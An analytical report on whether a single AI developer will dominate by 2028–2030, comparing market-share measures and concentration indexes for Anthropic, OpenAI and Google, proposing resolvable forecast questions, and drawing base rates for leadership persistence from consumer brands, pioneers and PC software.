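# Forecasting whether one AI developer will dominate by 2028 to 2030, and what winning would be worth

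## The claim that one developer will win the AI race

General-purpose AI models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software agents that write code or do office work with little supervision. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, researchers and computer chips. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, are in the lead.

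Investors, officials and people inside the companies often call this competition a race, and many of them expect one developer or country to be far ahead of the rest by about 2028 to 2030 and to collect an outsized reward. Some define winning in terms of customers, others in terms of the pace of research, and others in terms of military and political power. A claim that one developer will dominate is testable only if it specifies what share or lead the developer will hold, on what measure and for how long. Most public statements leave out all of these details.

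### What people mean by winning

In the commercial version of the claim, the best model takes the market. On 16 November 2026, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital told CNBC that AI had reached its "Google 2005" moment. He said that some twenty search engines had once competed and that the survivor captured 99% of all the upside in search. Gerstner expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take most of the value this time, and Altimeter is a major shareholder in both, as Lange reported in *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment* (2026). That financial interest matters less than the fact that his forecast has two winners, while search had one. Taken literally, the forecast counts against a single dominant developer.

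Outside observers have inferred that the developers themselves believe this claim. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper that favours combining many specialised models, says they expect whoever builds the most capable general model to capture the vast majority of the market. The Harvard economist Jason Furman says in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) that their valuations and capital spending are what one would expect from companies chasing a "winner-take-most" outcome, though he doubts they will get one.

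In a more dramatic version of the claim, the leader's model can do much of the work of improving AI. The leader then builds its next model sooner, that model is even better at research, and a follower with a weaker model falls further behind each round. Anthropic told investors something similar in a spring 2023 fundraising deck, which TechCrunch obtained and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) described. Anthropic predicted that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

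We are now in that window. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). But OpenAI and Google are still releasing models that compete with Claude, and the deck referred to "companies" in the plural. The prediction was about later cycles, so 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of it than 2026. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Even a strong loop would put one developer alone in front only if rivals could not soon start the same loop.

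In the political version of the claim, the winner gains lasting power. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026). He was talking about countries. *2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, is also about countries, and argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead over China of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic reasons that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments, which yields better algorithms and then a durable lead.

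A claim that one country will win the AI race does not imply that one developer will. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a temporary American lead might become a "durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. In the same essay, he expected several American companies to have the necessary chips, so the United States could win in his sense without any one developer dominating.

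Some people fear, or hope, that a single company will win the AI race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) advises regulators to treat AI developers as rational actors who believe that winning decides the fate of humanity, whether or not that belief is correct. Such a winner would need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether a technological lead could be turned into such an advantage.

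Nobody seems to know how large the lead would have to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China is far enough and getting no clear answer. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper, starting with the idea that transformative AI is two years away.

### A few large developers, or a commodity

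The main rival forecast is that a group of two to five large developers will last. Its best-known proponent is Amodei, whose view conflicts with the 2023 deck. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 13 February 2026, Amodei said he did not expect a monopoly and guessed at "three, maybe four" players, as in cloud computing. He argued that monopolies like Facebook come from network effects, where each user makes the service more valuable to the next. High costs of entry, he said, instead leave a small group of companies, because a newcomer must spend enormous sums and master difficult skills to enter a market where its arrival will lower profits.

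Amodei appealed to the economic concept of a Cournot equilibrium. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' output as given, and the price stays above cost when there are few firms. In the simplest case, with *n* identical firms and a straight-line demand curve, the margin over cost is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1). This factor is 1/2 for a monopolist and 1/4 for three firms, so each of three rivals earns half the monopolist's margin on every unit sold. On this view, AI can be a very good business even if no developer wins the race.

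Others also expect a small group of winners but disagree about its size. Mint's *AI boom*, an opinion piece from November 2026, calls the contest "mostly a winner-take-all" one but allows for two or three survivors. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Igor Pejic (2026) expects only Anthropic and Google to remain, because he thinks OpenAI will struggle to raise money on comparable terms. Gerstner also expected two winners, but named Anthropic and OpenAI. Their disagreement about the second company ought to lower anyone's confidence in naming a single winner.

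The other rival view is that models become an interchangeable commodity. Jared Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that large-scale training no longer gives developers a lasting advantage, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have reached frontier performance at far lower cost. Furman reaches a similar conclusion by looking at customers. Facebook users needed their friends to be there too, but one person can use ChatGPT and another Claude with no loss to either. Furman also compares better models to faster cars, which beyond a certain speed matter only to racing drivers. Cybersecurity and some advanced research may always need the best model, but most users can get by with a weaker one.

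These two camps disagree mainly about how the developers compete. Cournot's result assumes that firms compete by choosing how much to supply. If they undercut one another on price instead, and customers see no difference between the products, two firms are enough to drive the price down to cost. There is some evidence of undercutting. Mint reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had offered business customers discounts intended to beat Anthropic. But customers do see differences between the products. A blogger writing as Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that any one model loses its edge within three or four months, but points out that in October 2026 buyers on the model marketplace OpenRouter still paid about six times as much per unit of text for closed models as for open ones. Individual models therefore behave like commodities, but the leading developers have so far avoided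 becoming interchangeable by releasing a replacement before the old model's edge is gone.

The two rival views can also both be right. Maximilian Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) sorts possible futures by whether models become interchangeable and whether entry stays expensive. In one of the four resulting futures, AI resembles crude oil, a uniform product that only giant companies can afford to extract.

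Automated AI research could also keep any one developer from dominating, though it is usually cited as a reason the leader would pull far ahead. Amodei conceded to Patel that if models learn to build models, the ability might spread through the whole economy and leave nobody with a protected position.

### The developers in December 2026

Anthropic sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and programmers, and its coding agent, Claude Code, drove its growth in 2026. Its models are strongest at writing software and at tasks that take hours or days. On MirrorCode, a test of such long tasks, Mint found that a model Anthropic offered in July beat the leading model OpenAI released in the autumn.

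OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, with 1.2 billion weekly users. It earns money from subscriptions, advertising and business sales, including its coding agent, Codex. Its range is wider than Anthropic's and includes images and voice. Its latest models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, appear in *AI #196*, the 26 November roundup by the blogger thezvi.

Google sells access to its Gemini models and builds them into its search, office and cloud products. Pejic thinks Google's main strength is that it owns every layer, from the chips and data centres to the phones and search pages where people use the model.

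Behind these three, it is less clear which developers are at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, offers the Grok models and relies on the social network X to reach users. Meta has the open-weight Llama family and a personal agent called Muse, which has recently gained users by handling errands such as arranging dinners. Pejic thinks neither Grok nor Llama has much influence in the market.

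China's main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). They are strongest in cheap open-weight models, although Anthropic says they have begun to keep their best models private. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind the American frontier. Europe's leading developer is Mistral, based in Paris. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it among the major laboratories, but Furman does not consider Europe a contender.

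None of the four best-known American contenders has published a definition of winning. In October 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found no definition in any company filing and no market-share target for 2027. Anthropic's *2028* comes closest. It lists four fronts of competition (intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience), but these apply to countries, and Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line.

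### How likely, and how much

The claim combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is how likely a single developer is to reach a stated share or lead and keep it for a stated time. The second is how large the gain from winning would be, meaning how much more money or power the developer would have than if it finished second. The probability multiplied by this gain is roughly what matters to a developer or an investor.

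If Furman's comparison to cars is right, one developer might have the best model for years but earn little extra from most customers. If Amodei's comparison to cloud computing is right, three developers might each become enormously valuable without any of them dominating. Bankers' and company projections for 2030 show both Anthropic and OpenAI growing many times over, so today's valuations are poor evidence that investors expect just one developer to win.

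Belief in a large prize could also do harm even if the belief is false, because it could lead developers to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers that divide their computing power between research and customers. In the model, arriving early increases a developer's share of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys the stakes of all. Removing the contest for the prize, before changing anything else, closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinating. The size of this effect depends on the model's assumptions.

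### Five ideas from forecasting

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If your train was late on 10 of the last 50 mornings, the base rate is 20%, and a forecast for tomorrow should start there.

A forecaster also has to choose a reference class, the set of cases that count as comparable. Someone planning a kitchen renovation might estimate three months based on every renovation in the neighbourhood, but nine based only on those in old houses with bad wiring. No formula settles which group is right. Much of the disagreement about AI is over the choice of reference class. Gerstner compares AI to internet search and Amodei compares it to cloud computing, and each expects AI to turn out like the market he chose.

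The hazard rate is the chance that something ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. If the hazard stays at *h* per period, the chance of lasting *n* periods is (1 − *h*)^*n*. A working washing machine with a constant 10% chance of breaking down each year therefore has a 59% chance of lasting five years. Real hazards change over time; older machines, for example, fail more often. For the leading AI developer, the hazard is the chance of losing first place. In the runaway story, this hazard falls towards zero once AI does most of the research.

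You update a forecast by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If you think there is a 20% chance that it is raining, your odds are 1 to 4. Then a colleague walks in with a wet coat. If wet coats turn up 90% of the time in rain and 5% of the time otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 18, and your new odds are 18 to 4, or about 82%. An observation that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast. A new model topping a ranking is weak evidence of lasting leadership if new models usually top rankings for a while.

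The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast once the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Overconfident forecasts can score very badly. A 95% forecast that one developer will win scores 0.90 if none does. A single question about 2030 yields only one score, which comes too late to correct anything, so a forecaster also needs smaller questions that resolve sooner.

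## Turning the claim into questions with a clear answer

Suppose an investor says that Anthropic will dominate AI by 2030. To score that forecast, people who otherwise disagree must agree on whether it came true, and they couldn't do that here because the forecast doesn't say how to measure dominance. In autumn 2026, one person could have pointed to business spending and declared the forecast already correct, while another could have disagreed by pointing to chatbot websites, where ChatGPT gets about six times as many visits as Claude.

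Besides a measure, a level and a duration, the claim needs a deadline and a publisher whose figure will decide whether it came true. This version may still be a poor question, but it has a clear answer: "Anthropic will receive more than half of what US businesses spend on access to AI models in every quarter of 2029, according to Menlo Ventures."

### What to measure

Test scores come closest to what people mean by the best model. Outsiders can run the tests, and results arrive within days of a release. But a high score doesn't show that anyone buys the model, and a test stops being useful once several models answer nearly everything correctly. A three-point gap may also be trivial on one test and huge on another, so it helps to measure the gap by how many months the next developer takes to reach the same score.

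Customer spending shows what buyers value enough to pay for, but it is hard to measure. Published figures for the AI market in 2025 range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) attributes this 40-fold spread to differences in what each publisher includes. Adding up companies' revenues can count the same money twice. If a business pays $100 for a coding app and the app's maker pays $60 of that to Anthropic, the two companies' revenues total $160, although the customer spent only $100. After removing such overlaps and keeping only audit-grade figures, Dubach arrives at $63 billion to $73 billion.

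User counts measure reach, which matters for advertising and for habit. But they count someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe once a week the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), from the corporate card company Ramp's Econ Lab newsletter, reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Profit is a bad guide to who is winning before 2030, even though investors want it in the end. A developer that spends its income on training the next model can report a loss while pulling ahead of its rivals. The newsletter Big Technology reported that Anthropic had sizable losses just before its stock market listing.

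Computing power gives earlier warning than the other measures because a developer needs the chips before it can train the model. But it is only an input, so a developer that uses its chips wastefully can look stronger than it is. Companies other than the developers also control the most concentrated parts of the chip supply. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

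The last kind of dominance is control over others, meaning that one developer could prevent the rest from competing at all. People who fear a single winner care about this more than about market share. It is also the hardest kind to observe, because a company can have such power without using it.

### One market, an index of 4,070 and an index of 490

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's share in percent and add up the results:

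HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The HHI is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and near 0 when many tiny firms share it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four firms with a quarter of the market each. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version.

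In November 2026 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 55% of business spending on model access, the service that lets a company's own software send requests to a model. OpenAI received 31% and Google 9% (Menlo Ventures, *2026*, 2026). The squares of these shares add up to 4,067 (3,025 + 961 + 81), and the remaining 5% of spending could add at most 25 points, if it all went to one company. The index is therefore about 4,070, which is equivalent to roughly two and a half equal firms and is more than twice the guideline. The previous year's shares (40%, 27% and 21%) give about 2,770.

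Akimitsu gets an index of about 490 for what sounds like the same market, which corresponds to about twenty developers with equal shares. He counts the frontier models that each developer released in 2025, using a database of 164 such models kept by the research institute Epoch AI.

Both numbers can be right, because there can be many developers while a few receive most of the money. Akimitsu's count gives every model equal weight regardless of how many people use it, so it shows how many organisations can build these systems. Menlo weights each developer by the money it receives, which shows whose systems businesses choose to pay for.

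Akimitsu also computes an index from usage on OpenRouter. On 20 July 2026 the largest supplier there had 19% of usage and the index was 1,149. Usage and spending shares differ in large part because open models are priced low. In Menlo's figures, open models account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending.

Akimitsu argues that an HHI is informative when the market it measures includes the products customers would readily substitute for one another and excludes the rest. For a company that needs the best coding agent, the twentieth-best model is no substitute, so an HHI of 490 makes the market look far more competitive than it is. For judging whether rivals will be unable to catch up, the number of organisations that can build a strong model matters more than which one sells the most this year.

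The leader's own share is a clearer measure of dominance than either index, because neither can settle whether one developer dominates. Three equal firms have an HHI of 3,333, well into the highly concentrated range, even though none of them leads. Concentration can also rise because customers prefer the better product.

### Who asked whom

The 55% for Anthropic comes from Menlo, which lists Anthropic as one of its holdings and has a banner on its website congratulating the company on going public. The number is also an estimate, not a sum of invoices. The previous edition of Menlo's report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. For that edition, an outside research firm asked 495 AI decision-makers at US companies what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI operation and checked the result against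 published financial figures.

Two months after Menlo's survey put OpenAI's share at 27%, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, published a survey that put it at about 56%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the results and discloses the investment at the start. The 100 respondents were executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and they were not randomly sampled. The sample left out AI coding start-ups, whereas Menlo's includes start-ups, and Anthropic is strongest in coding. According to The Decoder, the executives expected OpenAI to have 53% of spending in 2026 and Anthropic 18%. Menlo's estimate for 2026 has Anthropic ahead by 24 points.

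Each investor reported that the company it had backed was ahead. They surveyed different people, which may explain most of the disagreement without any bad faith. But a question about "enterprise share" that didn't specify whose survey to use would have had two opposite answers that winter.

Model access is also only part of what businesses buy. Menlo's 2025 method excludes AI features built into existing software, and it counts subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work as applications. These omissions are large, since Menlo estimates that spending on the developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Among the big companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, the leading chat tool was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's office software, and 65% preferred to buy from an established supplier when they could. Enterprise surveys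 also leave out consumers, so they may miss most of OpenAI's income. Big Technology reported that, according to OpenAI, more than 40% of the company's revenue in April 2026 came from enterprises.

### Counting visitors and customers

ChatGPT's share of consumer use in the third quarter of 2026 was 31%, 56% or 81%, depending on the source and the measure.

The 56% is ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reported estimates for September from the analytics company Similarweb, which gave ChatGPT 56.4%, Gemini 25.0% and Claude 9.6%. With the four smaller services included, the HHI is about 3,920. These figures exclude app use, which is a serious gap because people have been moving from websites to apps. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its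 weekly users roughly tripled.

The marketing agency Graphite, also using Similarweb's data, counted mobile app use as well as website visits. This put ChatGPT's share at 81.4%, Claude's at 6.8% and Gemini's at 5%, according to the Russian news report *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Those shares raise the HHI to about 6,720. Graphite leaves out desktop apps because it has no reliable data on them. It has also stopped comparing AI use with search because it concluded that its March edition had probably undercounted searches in Google's Android app, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*.

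The 31% is a share of people rather than visits, so someone who opens ChatGPT ten times in a day counts once instead of ten times. Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, gave ChatGPT 30.7% of daily active users in September and Claude 14.9%, up from 1.4% in January. Its ranking also includes other large players, such as Gemini and Grok, which had 25.2% and 15.2% early in the year, as Fortune (2026) reported.

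Ramp measures the share of businesses that pay each developer anything at all, using spending data from more than 50,000 US businesses (VentureBeat, 2026). In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI arm, while 56.8% paid for some kind of AI. These shares overlap, so they can't be used to calculate an HHI, but they do show that at least 28.6% of businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is half of all the businesses that pay for AI. Economists call this multi-homing. An earlier edition, *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian), put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. Among consumers, by contrast, Apptopia finds that more than 80% use just one chatbot.

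| What the publisher counted | Period | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model access (Menlo Ventures) | 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | 4,070 |
| Visits to chatbot websites (Similarweb, in Infobae) | September 2026 | OpenAI, 56.4% | 3,920 |
| Website visits plus mobile app sessions (Graphite, in Search Engine Journal and *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*) | July to September 2026 | OpenAI, 81.4% | 6,720 |
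| Daily users of AI apps (Apptopia, in Big Technology) | September 2026 | OpenAI, 30.7% | Too few shares published |
| US businesses paying each developer (Ramp, in Econ Lab) | October 2026 | Anthropic, 44.8% | Shares overlap |
| Usage on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | 20 July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released (Akimitsu) | 2025 | Not given | 490 |

If the threshold for dominance is a share of one half, Anthropic already dominates business spending on model access, OpenAI dominates chatbot visits, and no company dominates daily app use or OpenRouter. An investor could choose the measure that suits the investment.

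### Level, duration and referee

50% is a natural threshold for shares that add up to 100%, because only one developer can exceed it. It doesn't work for Ramp's figures, where Anthropic and OpenAI could both pass 50% in the same month.

A holding period matters because these shares change quickly. OpenAI's share of enterprise spending in Menlo's series fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% two years later. Ramp's figure for Anthropic quadrupled in the year to April 2026. ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), and by September it had risen to 56%. With a threshold of 55% and no holding period, the answer would have changed twice in little more than a year. A longer period also makes the claim harder to satisfy. If a developer that has just passed one half has a 10% chance each quarter of falling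 back below it, it has a 73% chance of staying above it for the next three quarters.

The publisher of the data should have no stake in a developer, publish on a schedule and keep its method stable. Few sources of AI data meet all three conditions. Ramp's series comes close, and it is now available on a neutral site, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (*Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). The bank warns that the series doesn't count free tools or AI built into other software, and doesn't measure how heavily each business uses the tools it pays for.

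Three questions cover the commercial, technical and political meanings of winning. Each has two deadlines, 31 December 2028 and 31 December 2030. The answer is yes if any one developer meets the condition at any time from 1 January 2027 up to the deadline, even if it later falls back. A forecaster's probability for 2030 therefore can't be lower than for 2028. Companies under the same owner count as one developer.

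### A capability lead of at least 12 months

Will one developer's best model go unmatched by every rival for 12 months? The deciding figure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Let *L*(*t*) be the leader's best score on day *t* and *R*(*t*) the best score of any other developer. The answer is yes if, on some day in the period,

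*R*(*t*) < *L*(*t* − 12 months)

If a developer releases a model on 1 March 2027 that scores 170, and no rival has released one that scores at least 170 by 1 March 2028, the condition holds. It fails if a rival releases such a model in February 2028. The rule needs no separate holding period because it already requires a 12-month lead.

A model counts only if customers or independent testers can use it, and it counts from its release date. Epoch AI gets 90 days after the deadline to finish testing. Each model counts for the developer that trained it, even if its weights are open or it learned from a rival's outputs. If Epoch AI discontinues the index, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis replaces it for the whole period. If both indexes are discontinued, the question goes unscored.

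Twelve months is a demanding standard, since a new model typically stays ahead for three or four. The rule's weakness is that it relies on released models. A developer could have a long lead with models it has not released, and the answer would still be no. The rule can also overstate a lead if a rival holds back its best model for safety reasons.

### More than half of all model revenue

Will one developer receive more than half of all developers' model revenue in each of four consecutive quarters? All four quarters must fall between 1 January 2027 and the deadline. Model revenue means what a developer earns from its own general-purpose models through access fees, subscriptions, agents and advertising inside its chatbot. The total covers every company worldwide that trains and sells such models.

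When a customer buys a model through a cloud company or an app, only the money that reaches the developer counts, which avoids the double counting in Dubach's comparison. When a company bundles AI with office software, only a separately stated charge for the AI counts. Advertising around ordinary search results does not count, even when a model has written a summary at the top of the page. Those summaries already appear in 62% of US searches on Google, and counting the advertising around them could immediately give Google a majority.

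Each company's model revenue comes from its audited accounts if they report it separately. Otherwise, it is the median of estimates published within six months of the deadline, excluding those from any firm that owns shares in a developer or sells that developer's products. The question is not scored unless there are at least two estimates for each company that could change the answer. This rule will probably undercount Google, which has a strong incentive to give its models away with other products. Menlo's 55% is far from enough to settle the question, since it omits subscriptions, advertising and most of the world.

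### The power to stop rivals from competing

Will one developer prevent all of its main rivals from competing for 12 months in a row? The rivals are the five other developers with the highest scores on the Epoch index when the 12 months begin. The answer is yes if none of the five releases a model better than its own previous best during that time and the main cause is something the leading developer did or threatened to do. Cutting off their chips, sabotaging their systems or buying all five would count.

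A rival does not count as stopped if it runs out of money because customers left or if it joins a general pause. If a government shuts down the rivals and takes charge of the remaining developer, the answer is no, because the government has won. Since no statistic can establish the cause, a panel of five decides, and four must agree. The forecasters choose the panel before the question opens, and nobody with shares in a developer may serve.

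This rule counts only power that somebody uses or threatens to use. If a developer could crush its rivals but chose not to, the panel would vote no. A company powerful enough to get a yes vote might also be able to silence the panel. Forecasters therefore can't learn much by waiting for this question to resolve.

Forecasters can watch for ways a developer could come to dominate, such as controlling a scarce input to shut out competitors that need it. Economists call this foreclosure, and advanced packaging is an obvious candidate for such an input in AI. A forecaster could ask each year whether any developer has obtained exclusive rights to more than half of the world's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC does about 90% of that work, so a single contract with TSMC could be enough to pass that threshold.

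## How often leaders change in other technology markets

The chance that a company that leads in AI at the end of 2026 will still lead four years later has to be estimated from other markets, because AI developers have competed for too few years to provide a base rate. Leaders were still ahead four years later about 95% of the time in the most stable consumer markets, but only slightly more than half the time in personal computer software.

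These base rates show how long leads last but give little information about how large they become. Staying in first place is easier than dominating, because a company can lead a market with 30% of its sales, well below the threshold of half of all model revenue.

### Consumer brands since 1921

The longest record comes from consumer products. *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) identified the leading brand in 125 categories in 1921, 1962, 1982, 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010, and compared each date with the next. In 66% of these comparisons, the same brand led at both dates, as Chevrolet did among cars in 1962 and 1982 (strategy+business, *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*). A new brand took over in about 30%, and a former leader returned in 4%.

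According to the Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, 330 of 500 leaders kept first place and a former leader regained it in 18 cases. Those comebacks are 4% of all 500 cases but 11% of the 170 in which the lead changed, so the 4% figure understates how often fallen leaders return.

The 66% can't be converted into a single yearly hazard, because the intervals range from 5 to 41 years. A 66% chance of a leader surviving five years implies a hazard of 8% a year, while the same chance of surviving 41 years implies only 1%.

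The time it takes for half of the leaders to lose first place is easier to convert. If that time is *T* years and the yearly hazard *h* is constant, then (1 − *h*)^*T* = 1/2, so

*h* = 1 − (1/2)^(1/*T*)

and the chance of lasting four years is (1/2)^(4/*T*). Golder, Irwin and Mitra found that *T* ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. Twelve years gives a hazard of 5.6% and a 79% chance of lasting four years. Fifty-two years gives 1.3% and 95%. Leaders in food and household supplies lasted longer than average, leaders in clothing and durable goods lost their places sooner, and leads in recent eras were much shorter than in earlier ones.

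Comparing market leaders at dates many years apart misses any leader that lost first place and regained it in between. Golder, Irwin and Mitra also followed 883 product categories quarter by quarter from 2003 to 2008. They found that 1,004 brands lost first place and regained it within three quarters, and another 219 regained it after 4 to 16 quarters. A forecast that requires an unbroken lead should therefore assume that leaders lose first place more often than the long-interval comparisons suggest.

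### Pioneers and early leaders

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used articles and books written when each product was new to test whether the first company in a market keeps its lead. In 36 categories where they could compare the pioneer with later leaders, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning that they no longer sold the product under the original brand, and only 11% (four companies) still led.

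Earlier research found that almost half of pioneers were market leaders, but it relied on surveys of companies that still existed. In the best-known survey database, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers. Records written at the time correct for this because they include companies that people have since forgotten. In the 1960s, for example, *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants and a pioneer of restaurant franchising, a description most readers today would think referred to McDonald's.

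Early leaders did much better than pioneers. Golder and Tellis define an early leader as the company with the largest share when a market starts to grow quickly. On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer. About 53% of them still led at the time of the study, and only 8% had failed. In categories that began after the Second World War, 44% still led. Today's top AI developers resemble early leaders more than pioneers, since their market is already growing fast.

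The pioneers' own leads were often short, with a median of five years in the 16 post-war categories. If the risk of losing the lead were constant, that median would imply a 13% risk each year, a 57% chance of lasting four years, and a mean lead of seven or eight years. The actual mean was 12 years, so a few pioneers must have been much safer than the rest, and a single yearly risk fits them badly.

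### How long a lead would last by luck

It is hard to say whether 20 years in first place is a long time. Economists argued for decades about whether market leadership persists, without reaching agreement. In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), Dennis Mueller studied whether companies with unusually high profits keep them, and acknowledged that his conclusion about how far they do was subjective. In *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, Sutton (2004) tried to solve this problem by working out how long leads would last by luck alone.

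In Sutton's benchmark, a narrowing lead is as likely to widen again as to keep narrowing. Luck alone can still produce long leads. If two people bet a dollar on each toss of a coin all afternoon, one of them will often be ahead for most of it.

To apply this to companies, Sutton needed to know how much market shares normally move. He found that the variance of a company's yearly change in share rises in proportion to the share itself, so a company four times as large has swings about twice as large. Taking square roots removes this effect. If the leader has 36% of the market and its rival 25%, Sutton measures the gap as

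√36 − √25 = 1

and the typical yearly change in each square root is the same for large and small companies. He then drew random changes from each industry's own history, ran the simulation many times and counted how often the gap reached zero.

Sutton compared the results with yearly data on 45 Japanese manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers, which would distort the count, were rare there. Counting from the fifth year of data, the runner-up overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 industries. Luck alone would have produced an average of 14.7 such industries, and anything from 9.4 to 18.9 would have been unsurprising.

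Sutton found clearer evidence of an advantage for leaders in another test. He took the 18 industries in which the top two companies had drawn level and split the years after that into two halves. If only luck mattered, the companies should have drawn level again during the second half in about nine of these industries. They did so in five, and a number that low would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. Leads in these industries seem to have lasted somewhat longer than luck alone would explain, but luck explains most of their length.

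Sutton's counts also show that the hazard fell over time. The runner-up passed the leader in 9 of the 45 industries within five years, a hazard of 4.4% a year, and in only two more over the next ten years, a hazard of 0.6% a year. One likely reason is that the narrow leads disappeared early and the wide ones remained. The size of a company's lead, relative to how much market shares in its industry usually change, may therefore be a better guide to how long the lead will last than the average tenure of past leaders.

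Fast innovation didn't always change the ranking. The lead in cash registers changed repeatedly as makers moved from electromechanical machines to electronic ones and then to computer networks. Margarine makers also introduced new varieties very quickly, but their shares barely moved because rivals copied every success. In pocket calculators, the two leaders raced each other and both took share from everyone else. Sutton concluded that no single mechanism explains how long leaders last across industries.

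### Profits and the topple rate

"Topple rate" is management consultants' term for how quickly top companies drop out of the leading group. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review tracked 22,000 companies over four decades and found that only 17% of those well above their sector's average stayed there for the next five years. It also reported that the rate at which companies fall out of the Fortune 100 rose 60% over half a century.

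The 17% converts to a hazard of 30% a year, far higher than any figure for market leadership, but it measures shareholder returns. A share price jumps when investors learn that a company will earn more. After that, shareholders may earn only ordinary returns even if the company keeps its whole advantage, so a company could dominate its market for a decade and still leave this top group in the second year. The researchers also found that companies had more trouble staying ahead on revenue growth and profit margins. This is better evidence that leads have become shorter, but it doesn't provide a rate for losing first place in a market.

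### Personal computer software

The closest comparison with AI in this literature is personal computing in the 1980s and 1990s. *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009) studied 19 markets, including word processors, web browsers and microprocessors, and reported that leaders lasted an average of 3.8 years. Taken at face value, this implies that a leader has about a 26% chance of losing the lead each year and a 30% chance of keeping it for four years.

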